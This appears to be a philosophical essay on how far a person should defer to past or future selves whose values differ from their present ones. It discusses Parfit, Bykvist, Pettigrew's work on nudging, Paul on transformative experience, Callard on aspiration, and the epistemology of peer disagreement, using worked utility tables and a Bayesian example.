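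Deborah will approve of whatever she does. In other cases a person will disapprove of whatever he does, and Pettigrew reports that Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-frustrating. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who is thinking of getting married. If he marries he will prefer being single, and if he stays single he will prefer being married. His values might look like this:

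| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| His values if he marries | 4 | 6 |
| His values if he stays single | 9 | 7 |

Suppose he decides to defer to the self he will become. If he is going to marry, that self would rather be single, so he should stay single. But if he is going to stay single, that self would rather be married, so he should marry. Neither choice leads to a self who endorses it. Deborah would have the opposite problem. Each of her options leads to a self who endorses it, so deference would give her no reason to prefer waiting. Deferring to the self one will become settles a choice between two options only if that self would prefer the same option whatever one chose.

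Pettigrew's novelist, Cheragh, faces a similar difficulty. She has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would satisfy the standards she has now but not the higher ones. She will therefore wish she had not bothered if she writes it, but if she never does, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had.

Her case differs from the marriage in that, if her new standards would be better as well as stricter, the self who writes the novel will be the better judge of it. Cheragh can then defer to that self about the novel whether or not she writes it, and conclude that it would be less good than she now believes. This doesn't settle whether to write it. She may think a mediocre novel well worth writing if she will read other people's books with more discernment for the rest of her life, even though she won't enjoy rereading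 her own.

Bykvist's own solution is to judge a life by how the person would feel about it while leading it, not by how he would have felt about it if he had never led it. In the table, the man would value married life at 4 while married and single life at 7 while single, so he should stay single, although he will then envy his married friends. Pettigrew compares the same two figures but also gives some weight to what the person values at the time of the choice.

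McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts this solution in its broadest form. He agrees that when a choice will create one of two possible selves with conflicting preferences, it is prudent to create the one with higher well-being. He raises a question about another of Bykvist's examples, in which a man would prefer being married whichever he chose. As a husband he would hate his life. As a bachelor he would love his life, though he would love being married even more. Bykvist thinks the man should obviously stay single. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist may believe comparative preferences don't contribute to well-being when they conflict with how much a person likes or dislikes his life.

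An example from Pettigrew supports Bykvist's verdict. A cafeteria offers two menus. The first begins with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it ends with the sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it ends with the ice cream. Whichever menu he chooses, he will prefer ice cream to sorbet. He should obviously choose the first menu and enjoy the sorbet.

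These examples also cast doubt on a principle that Harman leaves open. According to this principle, a person should perform an act if she knows that she will reasonably prefer to have performed it whether or not she does. The man in Bykvist's second example will prefer to have married whether or not he marries, and that preference may be reasonable in either case. If he follows the principle, he will marry and hate his life.

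Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that we risk incoherence if we say that preferences determine what is *better* for us and desires determine what is *good* for us. In the second marriage example, both of the man's possible selves prefer married life, so it would be better for him than single life. Yet he would hate being married and love being single, so married life would be bad for him and single life good. It makes no sense to say that something bad for him is better for him than something good. Someone who wants to defer to a future self therefore has to decide whether to follow its preferences between lives or its feelings about the life it leads.

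### Attitudes to other times of life

The same question arises for a single life in which values change with age. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, represents a version of Nagel's example with these utilities:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

Moreno responds to a later paper in which Bykvist argues that how well a person fares at a given time depends only on what the person thinks of that time while living through it. On this view the person's well-being is 10 in youth and 7 in old age. Bykvist defends the view with the case of a man who, when young, values his youth at −2 and his old age at 2, and when old, values them at −4 and 4. His life seems to have improved, since he disliked being young and likes being old. But if we add the values he gives to his youth and his old age, the total is zero both when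 he is young and when he is old.

Moreno replies that a figure like the −5 in her table can represent two different attitudes. Someone who loves grapes may know that he will dislike them when he is old. If he says that it would be nice to have grapes at eighty, he probably means only that he would enjoy them now, and he doesn't care whether he gets any at eighty. That attitude is merely counterfactual, and Bykvist can safely ignore it. But someone may also mind, today, that he will one day live quietly. Since he will in fact live quietly, his present desire not to will go unsatisfied, and Moreno thinks it arbitrary to ignore this when assessing how well off he is when young.

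She concludes that "well-being at a time" covers two questions. The first is how well off the person is in his youth, which we find by adding up his attitudes at that time (10 − 5 = 5). The second is how good his youth is for him, which we find by adding up his attitudes toward it at every age (10 − 3 = 7). The corresponding figures for old age are 4 and 2. Both methods give a total of 9 for the whole life, whereas Bykvist's figures add up to 17.

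The young man with the petition differs from the man with the grapes because he thinks that a life spent guarding one's position is a poor life at any age, so he minds that he will lead one. If he merely had a taste for danger, he might be happy to let his older self enjoy a quiet evening at home. Bykvist's rule therefore suits tastes better than values. Likewise, if the man considering marriage believes that it is an unjust institution, his objection to marrying would remain even if he were sure to be a contented husband.

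### Making oneself easier to please

McKerlie advises people to create the self with more well-being. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they can do this either by changing the world or by learning to want what they already have. Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, discusses the worry that prudence would be neutral between the two. In his example, a woman called Faith has most prudential reason to become an astronaut, but a pill can change what she prefers. If she will end up equally satisfied either way, it is hard to see why she should train for years instead of taking the pill.

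The pill is guaranteed to work, so Dorsey doesn't base his answer on the practical difficulty of changing one's preferences. He also thinks that counting only the preferences she would have if fully informed and rational wouldn't help, because the pill could alter those too.

Dorsey answers that the good for Faith is the thing she wants, rather than the combination of wanting it and getting it. The thing is good for her because she wants it. So her prudential reasons are to bring about the things she wants, not to raise her total of satisfied preferences. Which things count depends on what she will prefer as matters stand, before she has altered anything. She therefore has a reason to become an astronaut and no comparable reason to take the pill. Dorsey calls taking the pill *aprudent*, meaning neither prudent nor imprudent. Faith is imprudent in failing to become an astronaut.

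Dorsey considers a preference that is only a whim. If Faith hardly cares about an impossible wish and could swap it for one she could fulfil, she may seem foolish to refuse. He replies that the total of satisfied preferences might give her a weak reason to swap, which would be enough to settle a trivial case. He also doubts that a preference someone would happily exchange represents what she values, so it may not affect her welfare.

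If Dorsey is right, someone can count future preferences equally without approving of the pill, and a defender of S can use his answer. But his answer works best when there is a clear fact about what a person will want if she does not interfere. Dorsey accepts that there may sometimes be no such fact, and that it is then indeterminate what prudence requires. Such cases may be quite common. The young man, for example, will love security if he takes the traineeship but not if he refuses it, and it is hard to say which choice counts as interfering.

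Parfit's conclusion gives a different objection to the pill. If Faith thinks exploring space is finer than whatever the pill would make her want, taking the pill would replace a value she accepts with one she thinks is worse. By her own standards this would be corruption, however satisfied she was afterwards. But if she wants to be an astronaut the way other people want a sports car, Parfit's argument does not apply. Many people have trained themselves to enjoy cheap food or early mornings, and they were not irrational to do so.

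### Approval that someone else has arranged

The pill is more troubling when someone else administers it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that governments may "nudge" people, which means presenting choices so that people are more likely to pick a particular option, without removing the others. A library cafeteria might list the healthy dishes first. Their test is whether the people affected would judge themselves better off afterwards if they thought clearly and knew the relevant facts.

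Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes up an objection that the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself have raised. Some nudges would pass the test only because they changed the person's values. Pettigrew imagines that the government nudges him into adopting a child. He gives these utilities for the two lives:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 12 | 8 |
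| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

He prefers to remain child-free, but he would be delighted after adopting, so the nudge passes. Pettigrew thinks this verdict seems wrong, because the government has led him to a goal he did not have and changed his goals in the process.

Pettigrew argues that requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge would not fix the problem. In his second case, he values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but if he adopts, these values fall to 12 and 8. He would approve of the nudge at both times, yet he would be exchanging a life he values highly for one he values very little. Pettigrew therefore proposes that the person's approval at each time should reflect the values of their past, present and future selves, combined using weights the person sets.

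Pettigrew gives the present self three times the weight of the future one. In the first case, becoming a parent is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, more than 12, so the nudge passes and Pettigrew accepts that it would be legitimate. In the second case, it is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than 120, so the nudge fails.

This is surprising, since he introduced the first case as one where the nudge seems wrong. The result also hardly depends on the weights he chose. If *w* is the weight of the future self, being a parent is worth 8 + 120*w*, which exceeds 12 whenever *w* is above one-thirtieth. The revised test deals with nudges that would leave people worse off by their later values. It does much less to answer the original complaint, because the 128 counts in favour of the nudge even though the nudge produced it. A government that could make people ecstatic about a life they had not wanted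 would easily pass the test.

Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But someone who wants to stay child-free need not find parents' values abhorrent. She may think that the friendships and voluntary work she has time for are more worthwhile. If a friend persuades her that she has underrated family life, she can examine the friend's reasons. When the government nudges her into adopting a child, she gets no chance to examine reasons, and her later approval does not make up for this.

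### Experiences one cannot imagine beforehand

The new parent may approve not only out of attachment but also because she has learned something. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have known otherwise, as a person who has only seen black and white cannot know what red looks like. She calls these experiences epistemically transformative and those that change a person's values personally transformative, and having a first child is often both.

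Paul compares such choices to an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love their new life, and that no mere human could understand why. According to Paul, you cannot decide rationally by comparing your present life with how good it would be to be a vampire, because you cannot imagine being one. You could estimate how much you would like it from what the vampires report, but Paul thinks that deciding such a personal matter this way would leave out your own perspective on how to live.

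She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and what new preferences it will bring. Someone who accepts the new life for this reason does give priority to a present value, because they already value the discovery. But wanting to discover these things is a weak basis for a decision. A long prison sentence would also reveal a new way of living and produce new preferences, and hardly anyone wants one. A person who is curious about parenthood but not about prison must already have some idea of which discoveries are worth making.

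The vampires' reports may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If a bite makes everyone enthusiastic about being a vampire, however bad that life really is, the vampires' enthusiasm is no better as evidence than the young man's predicted satisfaction with the law. Parents are more informative because they disagree. Some are unhappy, and some who love their children dearly still say they would advise other people against having any.

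### The aspirant

Paul concentrates on the moment of decision, but Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire important values gradually, by working at them. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student doesn't yet enjoy it much and may have to bribe herself to stay awake through a symphony. She takes the class because she believes music has a value she cannot yet properly see and wants to be able to see it, not because she wants the credits or hopes to impress anyone.

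Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she has only partly grasped. The student knows her grasp is poor. If asked why she was listening to the symphony, she would give an answer she expected to improve on later. Callard also denies that these reasons derive from another value the student already has. A wish to be cultured, for example, would explain why she valued music as a means to that end, but not how she came to value it for its own sake.

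The student learning to listen to Brahms may look like a counterexample to Parfit. She enjoys pop songs now, yet she gives up her evenings for a value she does not fully hold. She also measures herself against a later self who will hold it, which is a kind of deference. If a rational agent must give priority to the values it now accepts, perhaps she is irrational, but it would be absurd to say so.

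But she already judges that music is worth appreciating, even though she doesn't yet appreciate it, and Parfit's argument concerns such judgements. She is like someone who trusts a relative's word that security is worth having before it appeals to him, except that she is also trying to acquire the taste. A counterexample would be a person who rationally sought a value that he thought worse than the ones he had.

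Pettigrew's character Giang comes closer. He values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all. He would enjoy joining in when his friends joke, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He knows that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will drift towards hers.

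Giang hardly accepts the value of frivolity, since he cannot understand how anyone holds it. But he thinks Gail strikes the right balance. If he means that her way of living is better than his, he has two conflicting judgements, and neither is simply "his present values". He could give priority to either one. Parfit's conclusion rules out giving them equal weight only if Giang can say which he thinks is better justified. If Giang merely finds his seriousness lonely, he wants company, and seeing more of Gail is a sensible way to get it, whatever he thinks of frivolity.

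So neither case refutes Parfit, but both suggest that people can accept a value to varying degrees. His argument applies most easily to the young man, who has a settled contempt for security, and less easily to someone who partly sees the point of a way of life. Callard might object that calling the student's judgement a value she *already* holds makes her progress look too easy, as though her opinion were complete and she only had to start enjoying the music. That objection is fair, because the student may start with little more than the belief that her teacher hears something in the music that she cannot, and the content of her judgement will change as she learns.

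Even so, she has enough of the value to recognise some ways of failing. If she finished the class with a passion for expensive seats and for correcting how other people pronounce composers' names, she might be very glad she had taken it, but she would have failed by the standard she had when she enrolled. So she is not aiming at her later gladness, unlike someone who takes the class because she expects to be glad she did.

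Harman's example of the army reserves supports different conclusions depending on what the recruit already values. Harman imagines joining in peacetime, knowing that she would become tougher and more respectful of authority and would come to value these changes. At present she does not mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. She concludes that her predicted approval gives her no good reason to join, and Parfit would presumably agree. But another recruit might already think that she gives up too easily and admire the steadiness of a friend who has served. She could reasonably enlist in the hope of becoming like her friend, and she would have some idea of when to leave if the army was only teaching her to obey.

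## Why trust one's present values more than anyone else's

The recruit who enlists to become like her steady friend relies on her present judgement that steadiness is worth having. She has judged differently in the past and may do so again. Parfit raises this difficulty against his own conclusion. He says he may be struck by "the arrogance of my present certainty", since he has no obvious reason to assume that he is more likely to be right now than at other times. Someone who took this seriously might decide to give equal weight to all the values he holds over his life, as the Self-interest Theory (S) recommends.

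Parfit replies that the argument leads well beyond S. If the young man with the petition has no reason to think he judges better at twenty-five than at forty-five, he probably has no reason to think he judges better than other people either. If modesty makes him listen to the solicitor he will become, it should also make him listen to the solicitors who already exist. This leaves a defender of S with a dilemma:

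- If the sceptical argument succeeds, the young man should give equal weight to the competing ideals of everyone he thinks as likely to be right as himself. Parfit compares him to the "liberal" described by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who gives equal weight to the ideals of every well-informed and rational person.
- If it fails, the young man may give his own ideals more weight than other people's. But his reason for favouring them is that he accepts them, and he accepts only his present ideals now. So he should also give these more weight than the ideals he will accept later.

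Either way, the agent should not give equal weight to all the values he holds over his life and none to anyone else's. Parfit calls this an "indefensible mid-way position".

Parfit does not decide whether the sceptical argument succeeds. He is drawn to both answers, and regards this as an instance of what Nagel calls the conflict between the subjective and the objective. He can leave the question open when arguing against S, because S fails either way. But present values have priority only if the sceptical argument fails. If it succeeds, the young man's contempt for security is just one opinion among many.

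### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers who study disagreement call people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines you splitting a restaurant bill with four friends. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. You have both done this for years, and when you disagreed, each of you was right about half the time. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He thinks something similar about two meteorologists who study the same data and have equally good records. If one is 55 per cent confident of rain and the other 45 per cent, each should move towards the other's estimate.

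Elga defends the *equal weight view*, which says that when you find that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the question through, that you would be right in a disagreement of that kind. His main argument generalises his point about the friends who judge horse races. If you could reasonably be 70 per cent sure of being right each time you disagreed with a peer, then after a hundred disagreements you would think yourself the better judge, even though nobody had checked any answers. Elga compares this to testing your colour vision by looking at several walls and noting that each is the colour it looks to you.

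The philosopher Richard Foley defends keeping one's own view in a disagreement. As Christensen reports, Foley thinks that trusting my own faculties commits me to some trust in other people's, since theirs are much like mine. But this trust lapses when we disagree, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Elga's argument counts against this, because if the disagreement is my only evidence that the other person has gone wrong, it is equally good evidence that I have.

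Thomas Kelly has a different defence, which Elga calls the right-reasons view. If one of two peers has assessed the evidence correctly, that person may keep his opinion and the other should give hers up. This view fits neither side of Parfit's dilemma, because it rejects neutrality among people but gives the young man's values no extra weight for being his present ones. If the solicitor has understood the evidence about security and the young man has misread it, the young man should change his view today. Parfit can answer that he is discussing what it is rational to do given one's beliefs, and that the young man cannot himself tell which of them has misread the evidence. This answer is fair, but it means that the failure of the sceptical argument does not by itself establish that present values have priority.

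The equal weight view may seem to require people to give up most of their convictions. Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, observes that every philosophical thesis has opponents at least as well qualified as its supporters. He thinks that any philosopher who does not want to be a sceptic must allow that one can be justified in holding such a thesis anyway. Elga replies that we rarely count people as our peers on a question if we think them wrong about related ones, which is also why the solicitor seemed a poor judge to the young man. In Elga's example, Ann thinks her friend Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either, however clever and honest she thinks Beth is.

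By this test, the first side of the dilemma leads to something much narrower than Hare's liberalism. Parfit gives two descriptions of the people whose ideals would count: those the young man thinks are as likely to be right as he is, and those who are well informed and rational. Beth's case shows that these groups can differ widely. A reactionary judge may be well informed and rational, but the young man will not think she is as likely as he is to be right about how to live. His peers will mostly be people who share his outlook. They will include a like-minded friend of twenty-five, but may not include the solicitor. So even this narrower modesty does not support S, which counts the solicitor's values in full and the friend's not at all.

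However, Elga's test lets Ann rely on her other opinions when she judges Beth, and Beth could dismiss Ann in the same way. A sceptic can ask why Ann trusts her opinions about souls and rights any more than her opinion about abortion. If she sets aside all the disputed questions, she may know little about Beth except that Beth is as thoughtful as she is. Elga explains how people can keep their settled views without violating the equal weight view, but his explanation will reassure only those who already trust their other opinions.

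When people accept others as their peers, it matters how many of those peers hold a given view. Elga says that if ninety-nine people you regard as your equals in arithmetic agree on an answer different from yours, you should become extremely confident that they are right. The same reasoning about ideals would make the young man's later self almost irrelevant. The solicitor's opinion can outweigh the young man's on S, but on a view that is neutral among people, both opinions might count for very little against those of thousands of others.

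### Whether modesty undermines itself

Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the equal weight view is hard to believe because it is itself disputed. If I accept it and find that people I regard as peers reject it, I have to become less confident in it. Its defenders cannot simply say that opponents such as Kelly and Ralph Wedgwood are not their peers. Weatherson points out that, on Elga's formulation, whether someone counts as a peer depends on how good a judge one took them to be beforehand, so reaching a different conclusion is not enough to disqualify them.

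Neutrality about ideals has the same problem, because neutrality is itself an ideal. Suppose Hare's liberal meets a well-informed and rational nun who thinks people should live by the truth as they see it rather than compromise with their neighbours. If he gives her ideal the same weight as his own, he is no longer fully committed to giving ideals equal weight. If he makes an exception for neutrality, he favours one of his own values over everyone else's, which the sceptic called arrogant.

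This does not show that neutrality is wrong, since there could be a correct rule that nobody can confidently believe. Nor does it leave the young man as sure of himself as he was before. Suppose he has a credence of 0.8 that a life of risk is better than a life of security, and a friend he regards as his peer has a credence of 0.2. The equal weight view would here put him at about 0.5, while standing firm would leave him at 0.8. If he thinks each rule equally likely to be right and averages their advice, he ends up at

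0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

Someone who stands firm could object that averaging the two rules already concedes something to modesty. But the young man would need a reason to ignore his doubt altogether, and he has not found one. His doubt about the equal weight view weakens the case for neutrality, but he still has good reason to be less certain.

Parfit also worries that giving one's own values no more weight than competing ones may undermine one's belief in any of them. In an endnote he quotes Bernard Williams, who argues that deep attachments cannot be impartial, and that without them a person's life would lack the substance that gives him a reason to go on with it. There is also a practical problem, because if everyone formed their ideals by giving equal weight to everyone else's, nobody would have an ideal of their own to contribute.

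The diners avoid this problem because each does the sum before they compare answers. People could likewise make up their own minds about how to live before taking account of disagreement. But the diners can leave the question open until someone finds a calculator. Nobody has a comparable way to settle questions about risk and security, and the young man has to live in some way while he remains undecided. He may have good reason to live wholeheartedly by an ideal he is no longer sure of, because living half by one and half by another would achieve little of either. That doesn't give him a reason to be certain of the ideal.

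### Valuing more what one values more

If the sceptical argument fails, the young man may favour his own values. Parfit thinks the argument may fail because it seems absurd to tell someone not to value more what he values more, just as it is absurd to tell him not to believe what he believes.

This does not answer the charge of arrogance. If you told your friend in the restaurant, "I have to believe what I believe, so we owe $43 each," you would not have answered her. She is giving you a reason to change your belief, not asking you to hold a belief while not holding it. If you do change it, you will still believe whatever you then believe. In the same way, the young man can listen to the sceptic, become much less contemptuous of security, and still value most what he values most.

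Parfit could say that present values keep a kind of priority even if the sceptic wins the argument, because the young man will then be modest only because he now judges that he should be. But this priority is too weak to favour the values he started with, and the present values of a man who had come to accept complete neutrality among people would have it too.

The young man can better answer the charge by denying that keeping his values means claiming to be more reliable than anyone else. He might say that he and the solicitor can both be perfectly reasonable, since the same reasons permit more than one ideal. Christensen considers this "live-and-let-live" attitude for beliefs and rejects it. In his example, two doctors study the same patient and agree on all the evidence. One gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and is 65 per cent confident in theory A, while the other gives more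 weight to how well a theory fits the data and is 65 per cent confident in theory B. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot admit that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion just as well and still prescribe the treatment because she happens to hold her own.

The example is persuasive partly because one of the theories is true and the patient's life depends on which. In a later article, Christensen confines his discussion of disagreement to questions that are agreed to be matters of fact. How best to live may not be such a question. If there is no truth about whether risk or security is better, the young man cannot be less accurate than the solicitor, so the charge that he overrates his own reliability does not apply. Even if there is a truth, it may be that both lives are good and neither is better.

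But acting on an ideal often harms other people, as it does in the doctor's case. If the young man's petition succeeded, he could hardly tell a family about to lose its farm that their view of inheritance is just as reasonable as his, but that he happens to hold his own. The live-and-let-live answer is most plausible for decisions about his own life, such as whether to join the circus. Even there it shows only that he *may* put his present ideal first, not that he *must*, since on that answer the alternative is equally reasonable.

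### Why draw the line around a life

Parfit's dilemma leaves a defender of S needing a reason to count his own later values but not a stranger's, though he might deny that he needs one. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, agrees with Parfit that S is false, and thinks the best objection is the simplest, that aims such as achievement and the good of others seem no less rational than concern for oneself. But he finds the arguments from time "much less persuasive". He means the argument about the bias towards the near, the tendency to accept a smaller pleasure because it will come sooner. According to S, this bias is irrational but a bias in one's own favour is rational, and Parfit argues that nothing justifies the difference.

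Adams does not see why people who find S plausible should need a special argument here. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he does so without argument. He presumably thinks the difference is obvious, but a defender of S can say the same about the difference between persons and times. The dispute then rests on intuition, as it did with the simplest objection.

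Parfit's *Comments* (1986) appeared three years before Adams made this point, so it cannot be a reply. It partly anticipates Adams, who quotes a footnote in which Parfit admits that his simplest objection "hardly deserves the name" of argument. *Comments* also defends the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no deeper fact behind them. If so, it is less obvious that the boundary of a life has the importance S gives it. But Adams's point would survive, because someone could find it obvious that these connections matter.

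A defender of S could extend Adams's reply to values and say that his own later values obviously count and a stranger's do not. This is plausible if his later values count because fulfilling them will benefit him, since most people think they have special reason to care about their own good. But if they count because they might be right, the reply is implausible. Nobody finds it obvious that an opinion about inherited wealth is more likely to be true because he will hold it one day. The sceptical argument is about who is likely to be right, so Parfit's dilemma defeats only someone who defends S out of modesty. Someone who appeals to well-being never claimed that his later values were as likely to be right as his present ones.

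Parfit also argues more generally that a theory which makes reasons relative to the agent should also make them relative to the time of acting. He calls this the appeal to full relativity. Hammerton, in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, objects to it using a third kind of relativity, to the *patient*, the person an act affects. If reasons can be relative in three ways, it is less clear that consistency leads from S to the Present-aim Theory in particular. The dilemma about values does not need this general argument, because it depends on how far modesty extends.

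### What a later self inherits

Modesty could still favour the young man's later selves if they were better placed to judge than other people. They often will be in one respect, because the solicitor will have what the young man has learned and twenty more years of experience, while a stranger of forty-five has never worked in the young man's hostel for the homeless.

But a stranger's ignorance of the hostel is no reason to ignore her opinion. Elga's rule is that when a later self has forgotten something, you should ask what he would believe if reminded of it. The same rule works for other people. If a good weather forecaster doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the forecast she would give if she knew. Similarly, the young man can describe the hostel to an experienced solicitor and ask whether it changes her mind. His later self keeps an advantage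 over other people only in evidence that he cannot pass on to them, such as what it was like to work there, or how he feels on the morning after taking a large risk.

A later self also inherits earlier mistakes. Suppose the young man's credence in his own ideal is 0.7, and he learns whether someone else, either a stranger or his later self, agrees with it. The stranger judges the ideal independently. His later self has an even chance of repeating his present view without reconsidering it, and otherwise judges it afresh. When judging afresh, the other person is right 70 per cent of the time with no better evidence than the young man has, and 80 per cent of the time with further experience. Bayes' theorem gives the young man's new credence in each case.

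| Whose verdict he learns | If they agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger, 70 per cent reliable | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Later self, 70 per cent reliable | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Stranger, 80 per cent reliable | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Later self, 80 per cent reliable | 0.78 | 0.37 |

For example, when the more experienced later self disagrees, the young man's credence should fall to

(0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.37.

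Agreement from a later self counts for less than agreement from a stranger, because it may be mere habit. Disagreement counts for as much as it would from an equally reliable stranger, unless the later self might change his mind from tiredness, in which case it counts for less. A verdict's weight depends on the experience behind it, whoever has had that experience. The young man should favour his later self over a stranger only if the evidence he cannot share makes his later self more reliable.

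His later self is most likely to have an advantage over other people in judging what is worthwhile for someone like him. At forty-five, he may understand better than any stranger could whether a life of risk is good for a person with his fears and talents. He has much less reason to favour his later self's views on inherited wealth. A woman who has spent twenty years administering estates may know more about it than he ever will, and he can consult her now. If his values will change because he has forgotten the hostel or been worn down by work, his later self will have lost any advantage.

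Even where inheriting his earlier knowledge gives his later self an advantage, this does not support giving equal weight to all the values of his life, because he gains evidence as he ages. At twenty-five he remembers most of what he knew at fifteen and has learned much since, so he has reason to trust his present view of risk over his earlier one. If he expects to go on learning, he has reason to trust the view he will hold at forty-five more than either.

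## Desires that change without a change of mind

Experience gives the young man a reason to trust his later judgement of what is worthwhile, but not his later tastes. If he loves all-night parties at twenty-five and early nights at forty-five, neither preference is evidence against the other. The comparison with belief does not help either, because he can find both preferences sensible. Parfit therefore restricts his conclusion about values to desires whose loss involves a change of mind.

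He thinks countless desires fall outside it, even if every desire involves some kind of evaluation. There are far more worthwhile things than anyone has time to care about, so a person's concern can move from one to another without her deciding that the new one matters more. A woman who gives up the cello for gardening may still think as highly of the cello as before.

### The stranger, Venice and the poems

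Some desires are *conditional on their own persistence*, meaning the person wants the thing only if he still wants it when the time comes. Parfit's example is a wish to swim when the moon rises. If the person no longer wants to swim by then, he has no reason to do it. Bricker's example is a diner who wants dessert while ordering a huge meal but will not want it once he has eaten. The diner should compare whole courses of events, including what he will want in each. If his desire is conditional, he already prefers going without an unwanted dessert to having one, so his earlier and later preferences do not conflict.

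Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her hopes and fears about achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again and his desire will not last. He wants her to succeed whether or not he goes on caring. He will stop caring without having decided that her success matters less.

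In a longer example, someone works for fifty years to save Venice and makes regular payments to a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that the city should survive and that he should be one of the people who saved it, and he wants both even if he later stops wanting them. Then he develops a new passion, no longer cares about Venice, and would like to spend the money on something else.

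The desire-fulfilment version of the Self-interest Theory (S) appears to count his old desires as well as his new one. Suppose his desires about Venice had a strength of 6 for fifty years, and his new passion has a strength of 9 and will last for the ten years he has left. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, as Parfit finds plausible, the old desires come to 300 (6 × 50) and the new one to 90 (9 × 10). S would then imply that it is irrational for him to stop paying, although he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

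A defender of S could say that the man may ignore his old desires because he has changed his mind about Venice, but he may still think the city as precious as ever. This reply is clearly unavailable in a case from Parfit's own life. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without ever concluding that poetry was less worthwhile. If S is neutral between times, he has a strong reason to write poems now, though he no longer has "even the slightest desire to do so".

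### Why future desires should count if past ones do not

Most people would find that hard to believe. A defender of S who agrees must accept that a rational agent may ignore some desires because he no longer has them. Parfit then asks why the agent may not also ignore desires because he does not have them yet. The defender must also give up the claim that the force of a reason extends over time, since he admits that the would-be poet once had a reason to fulfil his desire and has none now.

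One natural answer is that a future desire, unlike a past one, will belong to someone who can still be pleased or disappointed. If the young man neglects his later wish for a comfortable home, he will be uncomfortable, whereas nobody is left to mind about the unwritten poems. This explains the difference well, but it appeals to satisfaction, and the desire-fulfilment theory counts a desire as fulfilled or thwarted even if the person never finds out. Many of its supporters also give weight to the wishes of the dead. On one version, if a man works for fifty years to save Venice and a flood destroys it after he dies, his life has gone less well because his work was in vain. It would be odd to accept this but give the same work no weight at all if he lost interest shortly before he died. The defender cannot separate the two cases by saying that the man who cared to the end never changed his mind,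 because the man who merely lost interest did not change his mind either.

Other philosophers deny that past desires matter. Pettigrew names Richard Brandt as a defender of this view, and says its supporters rely on cases such as the unwritten poems or R. M. Hare's example of someone who wanted as a boy to be a train driver. They find it peculiar for an adult to consult an ambition he has dropped. It is peculiar, but that does not answer Parfit's question of how a dropped ambition differs from one that has not yet formed.

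Hare's distinction between two kinds of desire suggests a better answer. A *now-for-now* desire is a desire to have something at the time one wants it, and a *now-for-then* desire is a desire to have it at some other time. The boy's wish to drive trains as a man was a now-for-then desire. If only now-for-now desires give reasons, his wish never gave the man any reason. But an old man's wish for a warm house will be a now-for-now desire when it comes, and his younger self can provide for it. A defender of S could then ignore the boy's ambition without treating desires differently merely because of when they are held.

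### Whether future desires count in themselves

In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) uses Hare's distinction to defend subjectivism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons ultimately depend on what she favours or disfavours. Parfit had argued in his later book *On What Matters* that subjectivists cannot explain why someone has a reason now to avoid future agony if she does not care about it now. Sobel replies that they can accept a Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which a person who will later have a reason to get something already has a reason to make it easier to get. The principle gives her a reason to prepare for whatever she will care about, without prescribing what that should be.

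This seems to give weight to past desires as well. If a child of five wants to drive a fire truck at fifty, it may seem that she will have a reason to drive one then. Sobel answers that the principle transfers only reasons that a person will have. If now-for-now desires are the only source of reasons, and at fifty she doesn't want to drive a fire truck, she will have no reason to, so the principle has nothing to transfer.

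Shemmer finds this restriction arbitrary and points out that most of the things people want for their own sake, such as dancing tonight, lie in the future. The Venice example strengthens the objection. A man who wants the city to outlast him has a now-for-then desire, so under this restriction it would give him no reason to contribute, even while he cares about nothing else. A defender could say that now-for-then desires count, but only while a person has them. That would fit all the examples, but it gives special status to the desires a person has when acting, which the Present-aim Theory allows and S does not.

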